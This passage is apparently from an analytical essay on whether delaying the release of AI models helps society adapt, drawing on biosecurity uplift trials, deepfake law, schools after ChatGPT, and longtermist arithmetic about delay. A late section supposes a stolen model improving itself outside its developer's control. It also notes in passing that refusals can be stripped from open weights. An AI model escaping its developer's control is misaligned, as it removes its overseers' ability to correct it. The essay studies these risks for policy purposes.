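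The models were also part of the problem. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the participants' conversations and notebooks for SecureBio, a biosecurity group, and the research institute RAND. In one task that began with a planning step on a computer, the original analysis had counted 56 people in the AI group as getting a key part of that step right. The review found that only 29 had started their last attempt with a plan that could have worked, and 12 of those succeeded. The success rate for the hands-on part may therefore have been as high as 41%, about double what the original count implied.

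Bad advice had therefore held people back, as had poor laboratory skills, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer made several of the same mistakes. They expect that a new trial could find a larger effect. It might not, because beginners with better plans would still have to do the laboratory work, at which more than half of the well-prepared people failed.

The models in the trial ran with their classifiers off, so they were a fair stand-in for downloadable models. The open-weight Kimi K2.6 scored about the same as GPT-5, one of the newest models in the trial, on Epoch AI's scale of general capability. If it is equally good at biology, the help that Hong and colleagues measured is already widely available, and the case for delay now depends on what later models can do.

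### What developers found in later models

Developers have become more worried in their assessments, though mostly about people who already have skills or money. In 2025 Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4, one of the models in the trial, had reached the level at which its policy required stricter safeguards, so it released the model with those safeguards, according to its *System card* (2025). Because this was a precaution, a later finding of modest help doesn't contradict it.

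Anthropic now uses two thresholds, CB-1 for help with known chemical or biological weapons and CB-2 for help with new ones. *CB Threat Models*, an unofficial set of notes on Anthropic's report, describes a planning exercise with Mythos Preview in which no participant produced a plan that experts judged both greatly improved by the model and realistic to carry out. In June 2026, Anthropic still placed Mythos 5 below CB-2, but called this judgement much less clear than for earlier models and thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

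Not every smaller or later model has been more worrying. Anthropic put Claude Opus 5 at CB-1. It judged that Claude Sonnet 5 gave limited help to people who couldn't otherwise develop biological weapons, though it was uncertain how much. SecureBio tested another developer's unreleased models and reported record scores on its written tests. It concluded that the models' potential to help experts plan something sophisticated remained a critical concern.

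Anthropic also changed the wording of its CB-2 threshold during the year, which makes its verdicts harder to compare. *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, from the policy-tracking site ConductAtlas, says the threshold used to describe help for moderately resourced teams with expert backing. Under the new wording, a model has to be able to replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but a model that greatly helped a competent team could meet the old threshold but not the new one.

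Restricting a model does little to slow the well-resourced teams that worry developers most. It does more to slow novices, but the trial suggests that models gave novices only modest help. Both points weaken the case for delay. However, the trial's models were a year older than Mythos 5, and none of the developers' findings comes from observing novices use a 2026 model in a lab.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of open models

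Instead of delaying release, a developer that wants to publish weights could remove the most hazardous biological texts from the training data, so that the model never learns them. A skilled user can remove built-in refusals, but filtering the training data leaves no hidden knowledge to recover.

Someone who has the texts that the developer filtered out can fill the gap by training the model further on them, or by giving them to the model along with a question. Filtering therefore works better against novices, who don't know what to look for, than against experts. A model that reasons well may also work out part of what the developer removed.

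The developer also has to decide which knowledge to filter out. Much of the knowledge that could help an attacker also helps people who develop vaccines, so a cautious filter would make the model less useful to them. xAI, which makes the Grok models, says that hostile and helpful uses of biology are becoming harder to tell apart as models improve. Developers can partly address this by keeping the full knowledge in a hosted model for vetted scientists and publishing only the filtered model.

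Filtering, like withholding weights, loses its effect if another developer publishes an equivalent model trained on the excluded texts, and it can't change models already public. Unlike a delay, it doesn't expire on a fixed date, so it could reduce the risk from a particular model for much of the time it takes to build physical defences.

### Whether a short delay is worth having

If defences improve slowly, a delay of a few months hardly changes how well prepared people are. In the simple model, a six-month delay cuts total harm by only 5% at a rate of $k = 0.1$.

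The record so far is also discouraging. When Toner wrote about adaptation buffers, she thought the buffer for models that help novices make known germs had already begun, based on a warning from OpenAI in 2025. Since then, the US government has spent 18 months replacing one screening policy with another that is not yet fully in force. Six more months at that pace would have achieved little.

The size of the possible loss is the best reason to want the six-month delay anyway. If a widely available model created a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of an attack that kills a million people (both numbers are invented), the expected toll would be 1,000 deaths a year, and a six-month delay would save 500 lives on average even if nobody built any defences. Someone who thinks the added chance is nearer 1 in a million would put the benefit at half a life, and might reasonably care more about the medical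 research that the delay held up. We can't tell from the trial which number is closer, because it measured success at laboratory tasks and not the chance of an attack.

A frightening demonstration might also get defences funded. The 2002 experiment led to the first screening software, and Hopkins lists biosecurity incidents among the reasons screening gained political support. ChinaTalk says trouble with AI in 2026, including the attack on Hugging Face, made officials take biological risks more seriously. But a demonstration can have this effect whether or not the developer then withholds the weights, and public attention may fade before the defences are finished.

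A short delay helps most when a defence is nearly ready. Delaying the spread of a dangerous model from September to November 2027 would mean that the American screening rules were in full effect before it spread, if they stay on schedule. With a two-month delay from March to May 2027, the model would still spread before then.

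## How laws, schools and public habits adjust

Some protection comes from changing rules and habits rather than building factories or patching software. Legislators can outlaw a harmful use, schools can change their exams, and families can agree on a password to check that a panicked phone call comes from a relative. These measures cost much less than a vaccine factory, but they can still take years because many people have to agree on a rule or change a habit.

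### Avoiding, defending and remedying

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* describes harm from AI as a chain of five events. Someone develops a capability, it spreads, somebody uses it in a way that could hurt people, that use succeeds, and wider damage follows. Withholding a model targets the second event, the spread. Adaptation targets the last three, which can still be changed once a capability exists and has spread. Society can avoid the harmful use, defend against it so that fewer attempts succeed, or remedy the effects of those that do.

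In the paper's example, a criminal uses a language model to write spear-phishing emails (scam messages tailored to each recipient), hoping to steal an arms manufacturer's documents and sell them to a foreign state. To avoid the attack, the company can make its employees' contact details harder to find, and the government can make punishment likely enough to deter criminals. To defend against it, the company can train staff to recognise scams, install software that flags suspicious messages, and restrict the most sensitive files to a few people, who need a colleague's approval to open them. Other measures limit the damage after a theft. If the company has planted false documents among the real ones, the buyer can't trust what it bought. The government can also discourage employees who know how the weapon works from going to work for the buyer, since documents often leave out practical know-how.

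If criminals make $N$ attempts a year, a fraction $p$ of them succeed and each success does $d$ of damage, the yearly harm is $Npd$. Cutting each factor by a fifth leaves $0.8^3$, or 51%, of the original harm. Three modest measures can therefore roughly halve the harm without restricting the model. In practice the factors affect each other. For example, sending an email costs almost nothing, so criminals who succeed less often may send more.

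Society can start adapting before a harm appears or only in response to it. The paper recommends staged release because it gives society more time to adapt. But it notes that society took decades to act against smoking after people widely understood its consequences, so time and knowledge are not always enough.

### The case for gradual release

In the simple model of harm, a delay leaves people better prepared only if they begin preparing before the capability spreads. Schools and banks may begin as soon as they hear of it, in which case their adjustment depends on how much time has passed. They may instead wait until people are using it, and then adjustment depends on exposure.

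OpenAI has long argued that people learn mainly from exposure. According to its *Planning for AGI and beyond*, a gradual transition lets people and institutions experience each system's benefits and drawbacks, adapt the economy and put regulation in place while the stakes are fairly low. Planning without that experience is hard because most expert predictions about AI have been wrong. The company also wants to learn from weaker systems so that it doesn't have only one chance to get a powerful one right.

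Waiting could also make the eventual shock larger, since developers keep improving their models in the meantime. Suppose the public could get two models a year apart, each one unit better than the last, or skip the first and get both units of improvement at once. If disruption grows with the square of the improvement, the two small steps cause 1 + 1 = 2 units of disruption and the large one causes 4. If disruption is proportional to the improvement, both routes cause 2, so waiting adds no disruption. OpenAI's essays assume something like the squared relationship but don't include measurements of it.

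OpenAI calls its policy iterative deployment, and its *Ten years* describes the policy as controversial at the time and one of the company's best decisions. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) wrote that the worry about releasing GPT-2's weights was misplaced in retrospect, but that it led OpenAI to discover this strategy. Miles Brundage, who used to head OpenAI's policy research, disputes the company's account of the GPT-2 release. He argues that releasing the model in stages was already iterative, and that many safety experts appreciated the caution given what people knew in 2019, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory*.

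OpenAI earns money when people use its models, so it has a commercial reason to believe that using them makes society safer. People can also learn about a capability through a hosted product without anyone publishing the weights. Students and teachers learned what language models could do from ChatGPT rather than from BLOOM, whose weights were public. The case for gradual exposure is therefore a reason to open hosted access early, but it gives little reason to want others to copy the model quickly. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* also allows for restricting a model to trusted users, or releasing only tools that the model had developed, if its risks became unacceptable.

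Releasing a model also doesn't expose people to everything it can do. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* describes an immense gap between how most people use AI and what it can already do. Narayanan told Tim O'Reilly that the speed of adoption depends on how fast people change their behaviour and organisations find new business models, which follows a different logic from technical progress. In *AI as Normal Technology*, he expects the transformative effects to unfold over decades. If he is right, a six-month delay removes little of the time society will have to adjust to a model's slower effects. Society has less time to adjust to fraud and fake images, because a few skilled or malicious people can start using a tool long before most of the public has tried it.

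### The case for waiting

In late 2022, OpenAI built Voice Engine, a model that can imitate a person's voice from a 15-second recording. The company began testing it privately with selected partners about a year later, and described it to the public on 29 March 2024 without releasing it widely. OpenAI's *Navigating the Challenges and Opportunities of Synthetic Voices* (2024) urged banks to stop accepting a customer's voice as proof of identity. It also called for policies to protect people's voices, public education about deceptive content, and better ways to trace where a recording came from.

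Banks could act on that warning without access to Voice Engine. But nearly 16 months later, Altman told a Federal Reserve conference that some financial institutions apparently still accepted voiceprints, Fortune (2025) reported. We can't tell from his remark how many banks had stopped by then. The effect of the delay is also hard to isolate, because other companies were selling voice cloning by early 2023. Even with a public demonstration and a real threat, the slower banks had not changed.

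On 21 January 2024, voters in New Hampshire received automated calls in which an imitation of President Biden's voice told them not to vote in the state's primary. Eighteen days later, on 8 February, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telephone calls, ruled that a 1991 law against unwanted calls with artificial voices covered voices made by AI. The ruling applied immediately. The FCC had opened an inquiry into AI and unwanted calls two months before the incident, and it could act on that preparation quickly because a suitable law already existed and Congress did not need to pass a new one.

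Before launching GPT-4 in March 2023, OpenAI spent six months on safety work. According to its *GPT-4 System Card*, it also asked forecasters with good records how changes to the launch would affect what it called acceleration risk, the risk that developers would race each other, lower their safety standards and bring powerful AI forward. The forecasters predicted that waiting another six months would reduce this risk, as would publicising the launch more quietly. The card does not report that they advised a delay. Their forecast was about the behaviour of rival developers and did not estimate how well schools, courts or voters would have used the extra time.

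OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* accepts that slowing down may be important to give society more time, even if developers have solved the technical safety problems. OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit* favours an organisation that could coordinate a slowdown in frontier development so that society's defences keep pace. Such a slowdown would leave more time between successive advances, whereas withholding one finished model while the frontier keeps moving makes the next public release a bigger jump.

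### Fake sexual images

The word deepfake comes from a Reddit user who in late 2017 posted pornographic videos with the faces of famous actresses swapped in. Making such a video took some skill and many pictures of the victim. Better image generators later removed most of that work and spread much faster than GPT-3 had.

OpenAI announced DALL-E 2, which makes pictures from written descriptions, on 6 April 2022. OpenAI had removed explicit images from the training data. It kept the model on its own servers and admitted users from a waiting list. Stability AI officially published the weights of its own image generator, Stable Diffusion, on 22 August, four and a half months later. OpenAI did not drop its waiting list until late September, about a month after people could download Stable Diffusion. Stable Diffusion came with a filter for sexual images, but users could switch it off on their own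 computers. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* lists fake intimate images and sexual images of children among the harms that open-weight models had already caused by 2024.

Several legislatures have responded by making it a crime to publish such images of people without their consent.

| Measure | Date | Years after first deepfakes | Years after Stable Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virginia extends its intimate-image crime to fakes | July 2019 | about 1.5 | before its release |
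| US federal crime | 19 May 2025 | 7.4 | 2.7 |
| US removal duty for platforms | 19 May 2026 | 8.4 | 3.7 |
| Deadline for EU countries to apply a 2024 directive | 14 June 2027 | 9.5 | 4.8 |

Both federal measures come from the Take It Down Act. According to National Law Review's *The Take It Down Act Takes Effect* (2026), the criminal part took effect as soon as President Trump signed the act. It covers anyone who knowingly publishes, or threatens to publish, certain intimate images without consent. A computer-made image counts if a reasonable viewer could not tell it from a real one. The threat of prosecution is meant to deter the abuse.

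The removal duty helps people whose images are already online. The FTC (2026), the American consumer-protection agency that enforces this duty, explains that platforms must give victims a way to report an image, then remove it and known identical copies within 48 hours of a valid request. Platforms had a year to prepare, the FTC notes, so victims had no right to use the remedy until a year after Congress agreed on it.

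Whether releasing Stable Diffusion six months later would have helped depends on why Congress acted when it did. If the law would have come in May 2025 regardless, the delay would have cut the time between the model's release and the federal criminal law from 33 months to 27. If Congress was responding to the number of victims, the law would probably have come about six months later too, leaving the gap at about 33 months.

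The history of American deepfake law mostly suggests that lawmakers act once many people feel exposed to a harm. A senator proposed a federal deepfake crime in December 2018, but Congress did not pass it. Senators introduced the Take It Down Act in June 2024, after schoolgirls in several states had found that classmates were making fake nude pictures of them. Lawmakers had known about deepfakes and had a draft law for years, but they acted only after many more constituents could picture their own children as victims. Virginia is a counterexample, since it changed its law within about 18 months of the first deepfakes.

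In Europe, the timing of the law depended more on the legislative calendar. The European Commission proposed its directive on violence against women in March 2022, before DALL-E 2 or Stable Diffusion was public, and the proposal already covered manipulated images. If Stable Diffusion had come out six months later, the directive would probably have kept its timetable, and Europeans would have had six months less exposure before the national laws implementing it took effect. The exposure would still have lasted more than four years, although some countries had laws of their own.

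In either case, a delay would have spared the people abused with the model during those months, unless their abusers had used another tool. But it could not have kept such tools scarce until the law was in place. Not all of the abuse results from open weights. Masnick (2026), in *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit*, criticises people's use of Grok, xAI's hosted model, to put real people, including children, into bathing suits. According to the National Law Review, an ordinary swimsuit photograph probably falls outside the Take It Down Act's definition of an intimate image. Better preparation for the spread of open models would not have closed that gap, because xAI controlled the product.

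Minnesota has tried to ban tools that undress people in pictures, and xAI has sued to block the law. Masnick condemns such tools but thinks the ban is clearly unconstitutional because it is so broad. He also thinks people should shun those who use them, though norms take time to form and have not yet caught up with the technology. Minnesota legislated faster than Congress, but a court may strike down a badly drafted ban, so speed alone is a poor measure of how well the law has adjusted.

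### Schools after ChatGPT

OpenAI's GPT-3 paper mentioned fraudulent essays 30 months before ChatGPT appeared on 30 November 2022. This gave schools an unusually long warning, but there is little sign that they used the time to prepare. Los Angeles blocked ChatGPT on its school networks within two weeks of the launch, and New York City followed in early January.

New York reversed its ban on 18 May 2023, about four and a half months later. Its schools chancellor, David Banks, wrote that the ban had reflected a knee-jerk fear that overlooked the technology's potential. Students could also easily get around the block by using ChatGPT on their own phones and at home.

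Exposure therefore got schools to respond within weeks, which two and a half years of advance notice had not done, but their response was still incomplete in 2025. In RAND surveys that year, 54% of American students and 53% of teachers of core subjects said they used AI for school, but only 45% of principals reported a school or district policy on it. Just over a third of district leaders said they trained students to use AI, and more than 80% of students said their teachers had not explicitly taught them how to use it for schoolwork.

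Some universities went back to supervised writing. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in May 2025 that sales of blue books, the paper booklets that American students use in exams, had risen that school year by more than 30% at Texas A&M University and nearly 50% at the University of Florida. At the University of California, Berkeley, sales had risen by 80% over two academic years. The University of Sydney allows AI in most coursework by default but uses supervised assessments to check what students can do without it.

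Peter Scarfe and colleagues at the University of Reading showed why universities could not rely on teachers to notice AI-written work. For a 2024 paper in *PLOS ONE*, they submitted take-home psychology exams written entirely by GPT-4 under the names of 33 invented students. The markers, who did not know about the experiment, failed to flag 94% of the submissions. On average, the AI submissions got better grades than real students' work. The test covered one department at one university, but it was realistic because the markers were doing their ordinary job.

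If OpenAI had launched ChatGPT six months later, at the end of May 2023, it would have arrived just before the summer holidays instead of in the middle of the school year. Teachers could have rewritten some assignments over the summer. This benefit is small, and a delay that ended during a school term would not have provided it. Schools had ignored GPT-3, so another six months without a product that students could use would probably not have led to many new policies.

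### Whether people learn to spot fakes

Most people are bad at recognising synthetic media, and knowing about it does not seem to help. In *As Good as a Coin Toss*, Di Cooke and colleagues (2024) asked 1,276 people to tell real pictures, videos and recordings from synthetic ones. On average, they did about as well as they would have by guessing. People who said they knew more about synthetic media did not do significantly better.

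Training helps more, though how much depends on the material. In a 2022 paper in *PNAS*, Sophie Nightingale and Hany Farid asked 315 people to sort real faces from computer-made ones, and they got 48% right. Another 219 people, who first learned about common flaws in such pictures and then got feedback after every answer, got 59% right. Their accuracy did not rise during the task, so the feedback added little or nothing to the initial lesson.

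Katie Gray and colleagues (2025) tested a shorter lesson, five minutes on flaws such as odd hairlines and the wrong number of teeth, in experiments with 664 people. Among people with ordinary face-recognition skills, those without training identified 31% of synthetic faces, and a separate group with training identified 51%. Among people with exceptional skills, the figures were 41% without training and 64% with it. For recorded speech, Kimberly Mai and colleagues (2023) found that 529 listeners caught 73% of fakes, and that hearing examples first improved this only slightly.

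The best evidence that experience helps people recognize AI output comes from text. Jenna Russell and colleagues (2025) asked people to judge whether each of 300 articles was written by a human or by AI. Those who rarely used language models did little better than guessing, but the majority vote of five people who often used them for writing was wrong about only one article. Their skill probably came from long practice with such text, which would support OpenAI's view that people learn from exposure. But five carefully chosen experts are a poor guide to how well ordinary users would do, and the study did not randomly assign anyone to use ChatGPT.

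Lessons on spotting fake faces by their teeth and hairlines also go out of date when a new generator gets those details right. Delaying one model's spread gives people time to learn its flaws, but that time is useful only if criminals keep using generators with the same flaws. If a bank requires staff to call customers back on a known number before moving money, that check works however convincing the voice is. People can learn this habit from a demonstration, years before most of them have heard a cloned voice.

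### Warnings and trust in genuine material

Warning people about fakes can make them more suspicious without making them better at telling fake pictures from genuine ones. Suppose people call 40% of fake pictures and 20% of genuine ones fake, and after a warning those rates rise to 60% and 40%. They catch more fakes, but they also reject twice as many genuine pictures, and the difference between the two rates is still 20 percentage points.

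Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi (2024) randomly labelled some news headlines as AI-generated in two experiments with 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. The label made people rate a headline as less accurate and less worth sharing, whether it was true or false and whether a human or an AI system had written it. The effect was modest, about a third as large as that of labelling a headline false, but it means that a label identifying only how a headline was made can reduce belief in accurate news.

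A deepfake can still influence people after a correct and specific warning that it is fake. Simon Clark and Stephan Lewandowsky (2026) ran three experiments, with 175, 275 and 223 people, in which participants watched a deepfake of someone confessing to a crime or other wrongdoing. Some first read a warning that this particular video was fake. The warning reduced the video's effect on judgements of the person's guilt, but many people still relied on the confession, including some who said they believed the warning. Labelling a faked confession or fake intimate image therefore helps the victim less than removing it.

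General suspicion can also help people who are caught doing something wrong. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* describes the liar's dividend, the advantage a public figure gets from dismissing real evidence as fake. Kaylyn Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested it on more than 15,000 American adults by showing them real political scandals, sometimes followed by the politician's false claim that the story was misinformation. The claim won back some support when people had read about the scandal, but not when they had seen it on video. The researchers collected their data before convincing AI video was common, so video evidence may now be easier to dismiss.

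### Adjustment or resignation

A society adjusts to AI when it reduces the harm that a given amount of AI use causes. It can also appear to have adjusted while the harm continues, because people have come to treat the harm as normal or stopped reporting it. New York's decision to lift its school ban on ChatGPT could reflect adjustment or mere acceptance of the harm, since the decision doesn't show whether students are learning.

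Hamsa Bastani and colleagues tested how AI chatbots affect learning in an experiment with nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey, published in *PNAS* in 2025. They randomly assigned classes to practise mathematics with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot, with a version that gave hints designed by teachers, or with no AI. Students with the ordinary chatbot did 48% better on the practice problems than those without AI, but 17% worse on a later exam taken without AI. These students did not realise that they had learned less. The version with hints raised practice scores by 127% and largely removed the loss on the exam.

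More exposure to the ordinary chatbot would not obviously have fixed the problem, because the students could not see it. Their teachers could detect it by comparing practice scores with results from an exam taken without AI. The hints were a successful adjustment, since students kept using AI and mostly avoided the harm. Many American students, by contrast, seem to be using AI while worrying about its effects. RAND found that the share using AI for homework rose from 48% to 62% between May and December 2025. By December, about two-thirds of students also thought that using AI more for schoolwork would harm their critical thinking.

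A fall in complaints about fake intimate images could mean that abusers are making fewer of them or that victims have decided reporting them is pointless. The FTC could distinguish between these explanations by comparing removal requests with anonymous surveys of how many people have been victims, and by recording how often platforms meet the 48-hour removal limit and how often the same image reappears.

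## When a temporary delay has permanent effects

If Stability AI had released Stable Diffusion six months later, some people would have escaped abuse during those months, but such tools would probably have been just as common by 2026. Many benefits of delay similarly matter a great deal to the people who live through the transition, but a century later nobody could tell from the state of the world whether the delay had happened. A delay makes a lasting difference to society only if it changes where society ends up or prevents something irreversible.

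### Changing the date or changing the course

Beckstead (2013), in *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*, describes the world's trajectory as a set of graphs of wealth, technology, happiness and so on over time. An action can move the world along its trajectory faster or slower, or it can change the trajectory itself. Beckstead's example of a change in speed is the light bulb. Someone else would eventually have invented it, so Thomas Edison mainly gave people electric light sooner. The US Constitution changed the trajectory, because its writers could easily have written a different document, and the one they wrote is now hard to change.

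The philosopher Toby Ord, in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, puts the distinction into mathematical form. He plots the value of human life at each moment against time, so that the area under the curve is the total value of the future, and he counts a good year in the distant future as equal to a good year now. A delay to all progress shifts the rest of the curve to the right. If humanity's end date is fixed, for example by the death of the sun, a delay of $D$ years adds $D$ years at today's level and cuts $D$ years off the end. With $v_0$ for the value of a year today and $v_\tau$ for the value of a year at the end, the total changes by about

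$$-(v_\tau - v_0)D.$$

If a year is worth 1 unit today and humanity's last year would be worth 10, a one-year delay loses 9 units, whether humanity lasts a thousand years or a million. A permanent improvement of 0.01 units a year is worth 10 units over a thousand years and 10,000 over a million. So if the future is long enough, even a small permanent change matters more than a temporary delay.

Delay becomes beneficial if progress itself causes human extinction. Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress*, an essay by Ord, describes a hypothetical technology, more accessible and more destructive than nuclear weapons, that inevitably leads to extinction soon after its discovery. A one-year delay postpones both the discovery and the extinction. Humanity still goes extinct, but it gains an extra year at today's level, worth 1 unit.

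Both results apply to a delay of everything at once. Withholding an AI model delays one technology while work on defences, laws and other technologies continues. Ord acknowledges that real efforts to change the pace of progress would affect some areas more than others, and that these uneven effects could matter most in the long run. An uneven delay can change the order of events. For example, a temporary delay may change the outcome permanently if it lets a vaccine factory open before a dangerous biological model spreads.

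### Significance, persistence and contingency

*The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework* (MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder, 2022) offers a way to estimate how much of a long-lasting effect is due to one decision. It compares what happens after an event with what would have happened otherwise. Let $V$ be the total value or harm that some feature of the world contributes, and let $T$ be how long the feature lasts. The event changes these by $\Delta V$ and $\Delta T$.

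Suppose a developer can publish the weights of a hacking model now or in a year. The model would do 50 units of harm a year until a fixed date a century from now, when the last software it can attack goes out of use. A century is far too long for a real hacking model, but it keeps the arithmetic simple. The event in the table is publishing now.

| Term | Definition | In this example |
|---|---|---|
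| Significance | Average harm per year during the extra time, $\Delta V/\Delta T$ | 50 units a year |
| Persistence | How long the harm lasts if the event happens, $T$ | 100 years |
| Contingency | Share of that time that is due to the event, $\Delta T/T$ | 1 year in 100, or 1% |

Multiplying the three gives $50 \times 100 \times 0.01 = 50$ units. This is one year's harm out of a total of 5,000 units, so waiting a year reduces the harm by 1%.

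Even that 1% depends on the fixed end date. If people would instead take 100 years from publication to replace the software, the delay would make the harm start later but it would still last 100 years, so contingency would be zero.

Contingency as defined here also measures time, which can mislead when some years are much worse than others. In the simple model of harm, with defenders already at work and improving at $k = 0.5$, 39% of the total harm occurs in the first year. Postponing the model's spread by a year would remove that 39% but shorten a century of harm by only 1%. MacAskill and colleagues describe an alternative version of their framework in which contingency is the share of the total value that depends on the event, $\Delta V/V$. That version gives 39% here and is the better guide to this kind of delay.

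The framework can handle uncertainty with expected values. Suppose that delaying the model that does 50 units of harm every year by one year has a 10% chance of preventing the harm altogether, because software makers finish replacing the vulnerable programs in time. Otherwise, the harm just starts a year later. The expected duration of the harm falls from 100 years to $0.9 \times 99 = 89.1$, a drop of 10.9 years. Ten of those years come from the 10% chance of prevention, and only 0.9 from the later start. So the long-run value of a delay depends mostly on whether it has a real chance of changing the outcome.

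### Preventing an irreversible catastrophe

The clearest case of a permanent effect is an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction or a collapse from which civilisation can't recover. Ord argues that preventing one meets the test of contingency more easily than most other attempts to improve the distant future. If one person misses a scientific discovery, someone else will usually make it later, but nobody can reverse an extinction.

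As another example, suppose a model creates a 1% chance each year of an irreversible catastrophe from the day it spreads until protection is in place. After $n$ years of exposure, the chance that the catastrophe has happened is $1 - 0.99^n$. If protection would arrive ten years after the model was originally going to spread, a one-year delay has the following effects.

| Delay to spread | Delay to protection | Years of exposure | Chance of catastrophe |
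|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 10 | 9.6% |
| 1 year | None | 9 | 8.6% |
| 1 year | 6 months | 9.5 | 9.1% |
| 1 year | 1 year | 10 | 9.6% |
| 1 year | 2 years | 11 | 10.5% |

The delay lowers the chance of catastrophe by about 0.9 percentage points if protection stays on schedule. If protection is also delayed by a year, there is no reduction. In the last row, the restriction keeps the model from the people building the defences and delays their work by more than it delays the spread, so catastrophe becomes more likely.

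If protection never comes, a delay makes almost no difference to the chance of catastrophe, which is 86.6% after 200 years of exposure and 86.5% after 199. A delay that reduces exposure is therefore most valuable when protection is certain to come and the delay doesn't postpone it. Vaccine factories and clean air in buildings take years to provide, but a government can work on both without the withheld model.

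One objection to delay is that another developer might soon publish an equivalent model anyway. If that happens four months after the original date, the delay reduces exposure by four months instead of twelve, and the chance of catastrophe is 9.3%. In this example, the other developer's release removes two-thirds of the delay's benefit, and it would remove all of it only if it came on the original date.

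A gain of 0.9 percentage points could outweigh very large losses. Ord calculates that if humanity lasts a million years, most of them at a high plateau, advancing all progress by one year is worth about as much as a one-in-a-million improvement in humanity's chance of survival. The one-year delay in the second row of the table raises that chance by about 1%, from 90.4% to 91.4%. On Ord's assumptions, that gain is worth about ten thousand times what would be lost by delaying all progress for a year.

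That result should be treated with caution because it depends on an invented yearly risk. An irreversible catastrophe has never happened, so we have no past cases from which to estimate how likely a particular model is to cause one. The laboratory trial with novices can't be used to estimate this either. The arithmetic is a good reason to take small chances of irreversible loss seriously, but it is not evidence that delaying any particular model reduces them.

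### Rules and standards set early

An early choice can also last because it is too hard to change later. Social scientists call this path dependence, and Beckstead uses the QWERTY keyboard as an example. The layout suited early typewriters, and it is still used because many people learned it and it is useful for everyone to have the same kind of keyboard. Beckstead points out that values can last for a different reason, because future people can usually fix a problem they inherit, but they won't try if their values have changed and they no longer see it as a problem.

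A delay could have a permanent effect if it gave people time to establish a good standard before a bad one took hold. For instance, governments might agree on how to test models for dangerous biological abilities while only a few companies can build such models. Companies that reached the frontier later might then have to pass the same tests to sell their products.

The objection that someone else would soon have done the same thing is weaker for rules than for models. Cottier estimated that another group would have discovered what GPT-3 showed within about six months. We have less reason to think that different officials, meeting in a different year after different events, would write the same rules. Ord similarly argues that if the values that guide humanity become fixed at some date, improvements made before then could last as long as humanity does.

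So far, however, rules about AI have not lasted long enough to fit this argument. The US government replaced its 2024 policy on DNA screening within about two and a half years, New York's schools dropped their ban on ChatGPT after four and a half months, and Anthropic reworded one of its thresholds for biological risk within a year. Later versions of any of these rules may still turn out to be lasting.

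The staged release of GPT-2 is perhaps the best example of a delay with effects that outlasted it, if Altman is right that it led OpenAI to its policy of releasing AI gradually. But OpenAI also had commercial reasons to release its models to customers early, so it might have adopted much the same policy without the GPT-2 episode.

A delay can also do lasting damage if it gives officials time to entrench a bad rule. Before a capability spreads, officials know less about how people will use it, and they may rely heavily on the developers that already have it. A licensing system meant to last for a year of delay could become permanent because the licensed companies come to depend on it. Kapoor and Narayanan's warning about the growth of government powers under non-proliferation is partly about this risk.

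The keyboard and the Constitution are good evidence that early choices can persist, but the claim that delaying an AI model would lead to better lasting rules still rests on analogy.

### Who leads AI development

The spread of today's models may also affect who builds much more powerful ones later. Cottier studied GPT-3 partly for this reason. He was concerned with transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. He argued that the spread of AI technology affects the path to such systems in four ways.

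The spread of a frontier model can bring transformative AI sooner, because even the leading developer won't make every discovery it needs first and benefits from what its followers publish. Spread can also change who leads and by how much, because followers who copy earlier work can catch up more cheaply and may then overtake. It increases the number of developers close to the front, which may make each less willing to spend time and money on safety. It also gives more people the chance to cause a catastrophe, by misusing a system or losing control of it.

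Cottier's best guess was that spread speeds up progress overall, since more people work on making AI capable than on making it safe. He also suspected that AI would help attackers more than defenders. But he said he had not reached thoroughly reasoned conclusions about the benefits and harms of spread. He recommended slowing the spread of only harmful technology and speeding up the spread of tools that make AI safer.

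Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025) use the third effect to argue, in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, that slowing proliferation gives people time to establish safety practices before more developers reach the frontier and coordination becomes harder. For example, if each developer independently has a 95% chance of keeping to a safety agreement, there is an 86% chance that three developers will all keep to it, but only a 60% chance that ten will.

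Delaying the arrival of the other seven helps permanently only if the first three use the time to reach an agreement that the newcomers then join. Clymer and colleagues say that most safety practices take more than two years to prepare. The gap between the best closed and open-weight models in 2026 was usually a few months, so several more months would not be enough unless developers had already done most of the preparation.

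Withholding a model also wouldn't necessarily limit the number of leading developers. OpenAI's restrictions on GPT-3 did little to slow DeepMind. They did slow groups that couldn't afford to train their own model, but those groups were unlikely to take part in negotiations among the leading developers.

Chip controls are a more plausible way to keep the number of leaders small, because they limit who can build a world-class computing cluster. Their effect could still be temporary if the excluded developers learn to make enough of their own chips. The controls would then have helped create a rival supply that the governments imposing them couldn't restrict.

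How long a lead lasts also matters. If every developer improves at the same steady pace, a three-month lead remains a three-month lead and may never be decisive. AI systems that speed up AI research could change that. If a later system made as much progress in a month as people now make in a year, a three-month lead at that point would equal three years of progress at today's pace. Clymer and colleagues describe how such acceleration might happen, but call the scenarios speculative and say they are highly uncertain whether rapid improvement would follow.

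Such acceleration would also make a leaked or stolen model more dangerous, since it might keep improving itself, or help its new owners build better models, outside its developer's control. Delaying the theft by a few months could then matter much more than a similar delay did for GPT-3, whose weights did not change after training. Protecting the weights would be especially important because a thief would get the model without having to catch up with its developer.

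There is good evidence that models spread and that leads in AI have been short, but none as good that delaying the spread of one model has changed who leads in the long run. The argument that a delay could do this becomes much stronger if AI research speeds up sharply. Until then, other developers' rapid progress is a powerful objection to it.

### Lasting costs of delay

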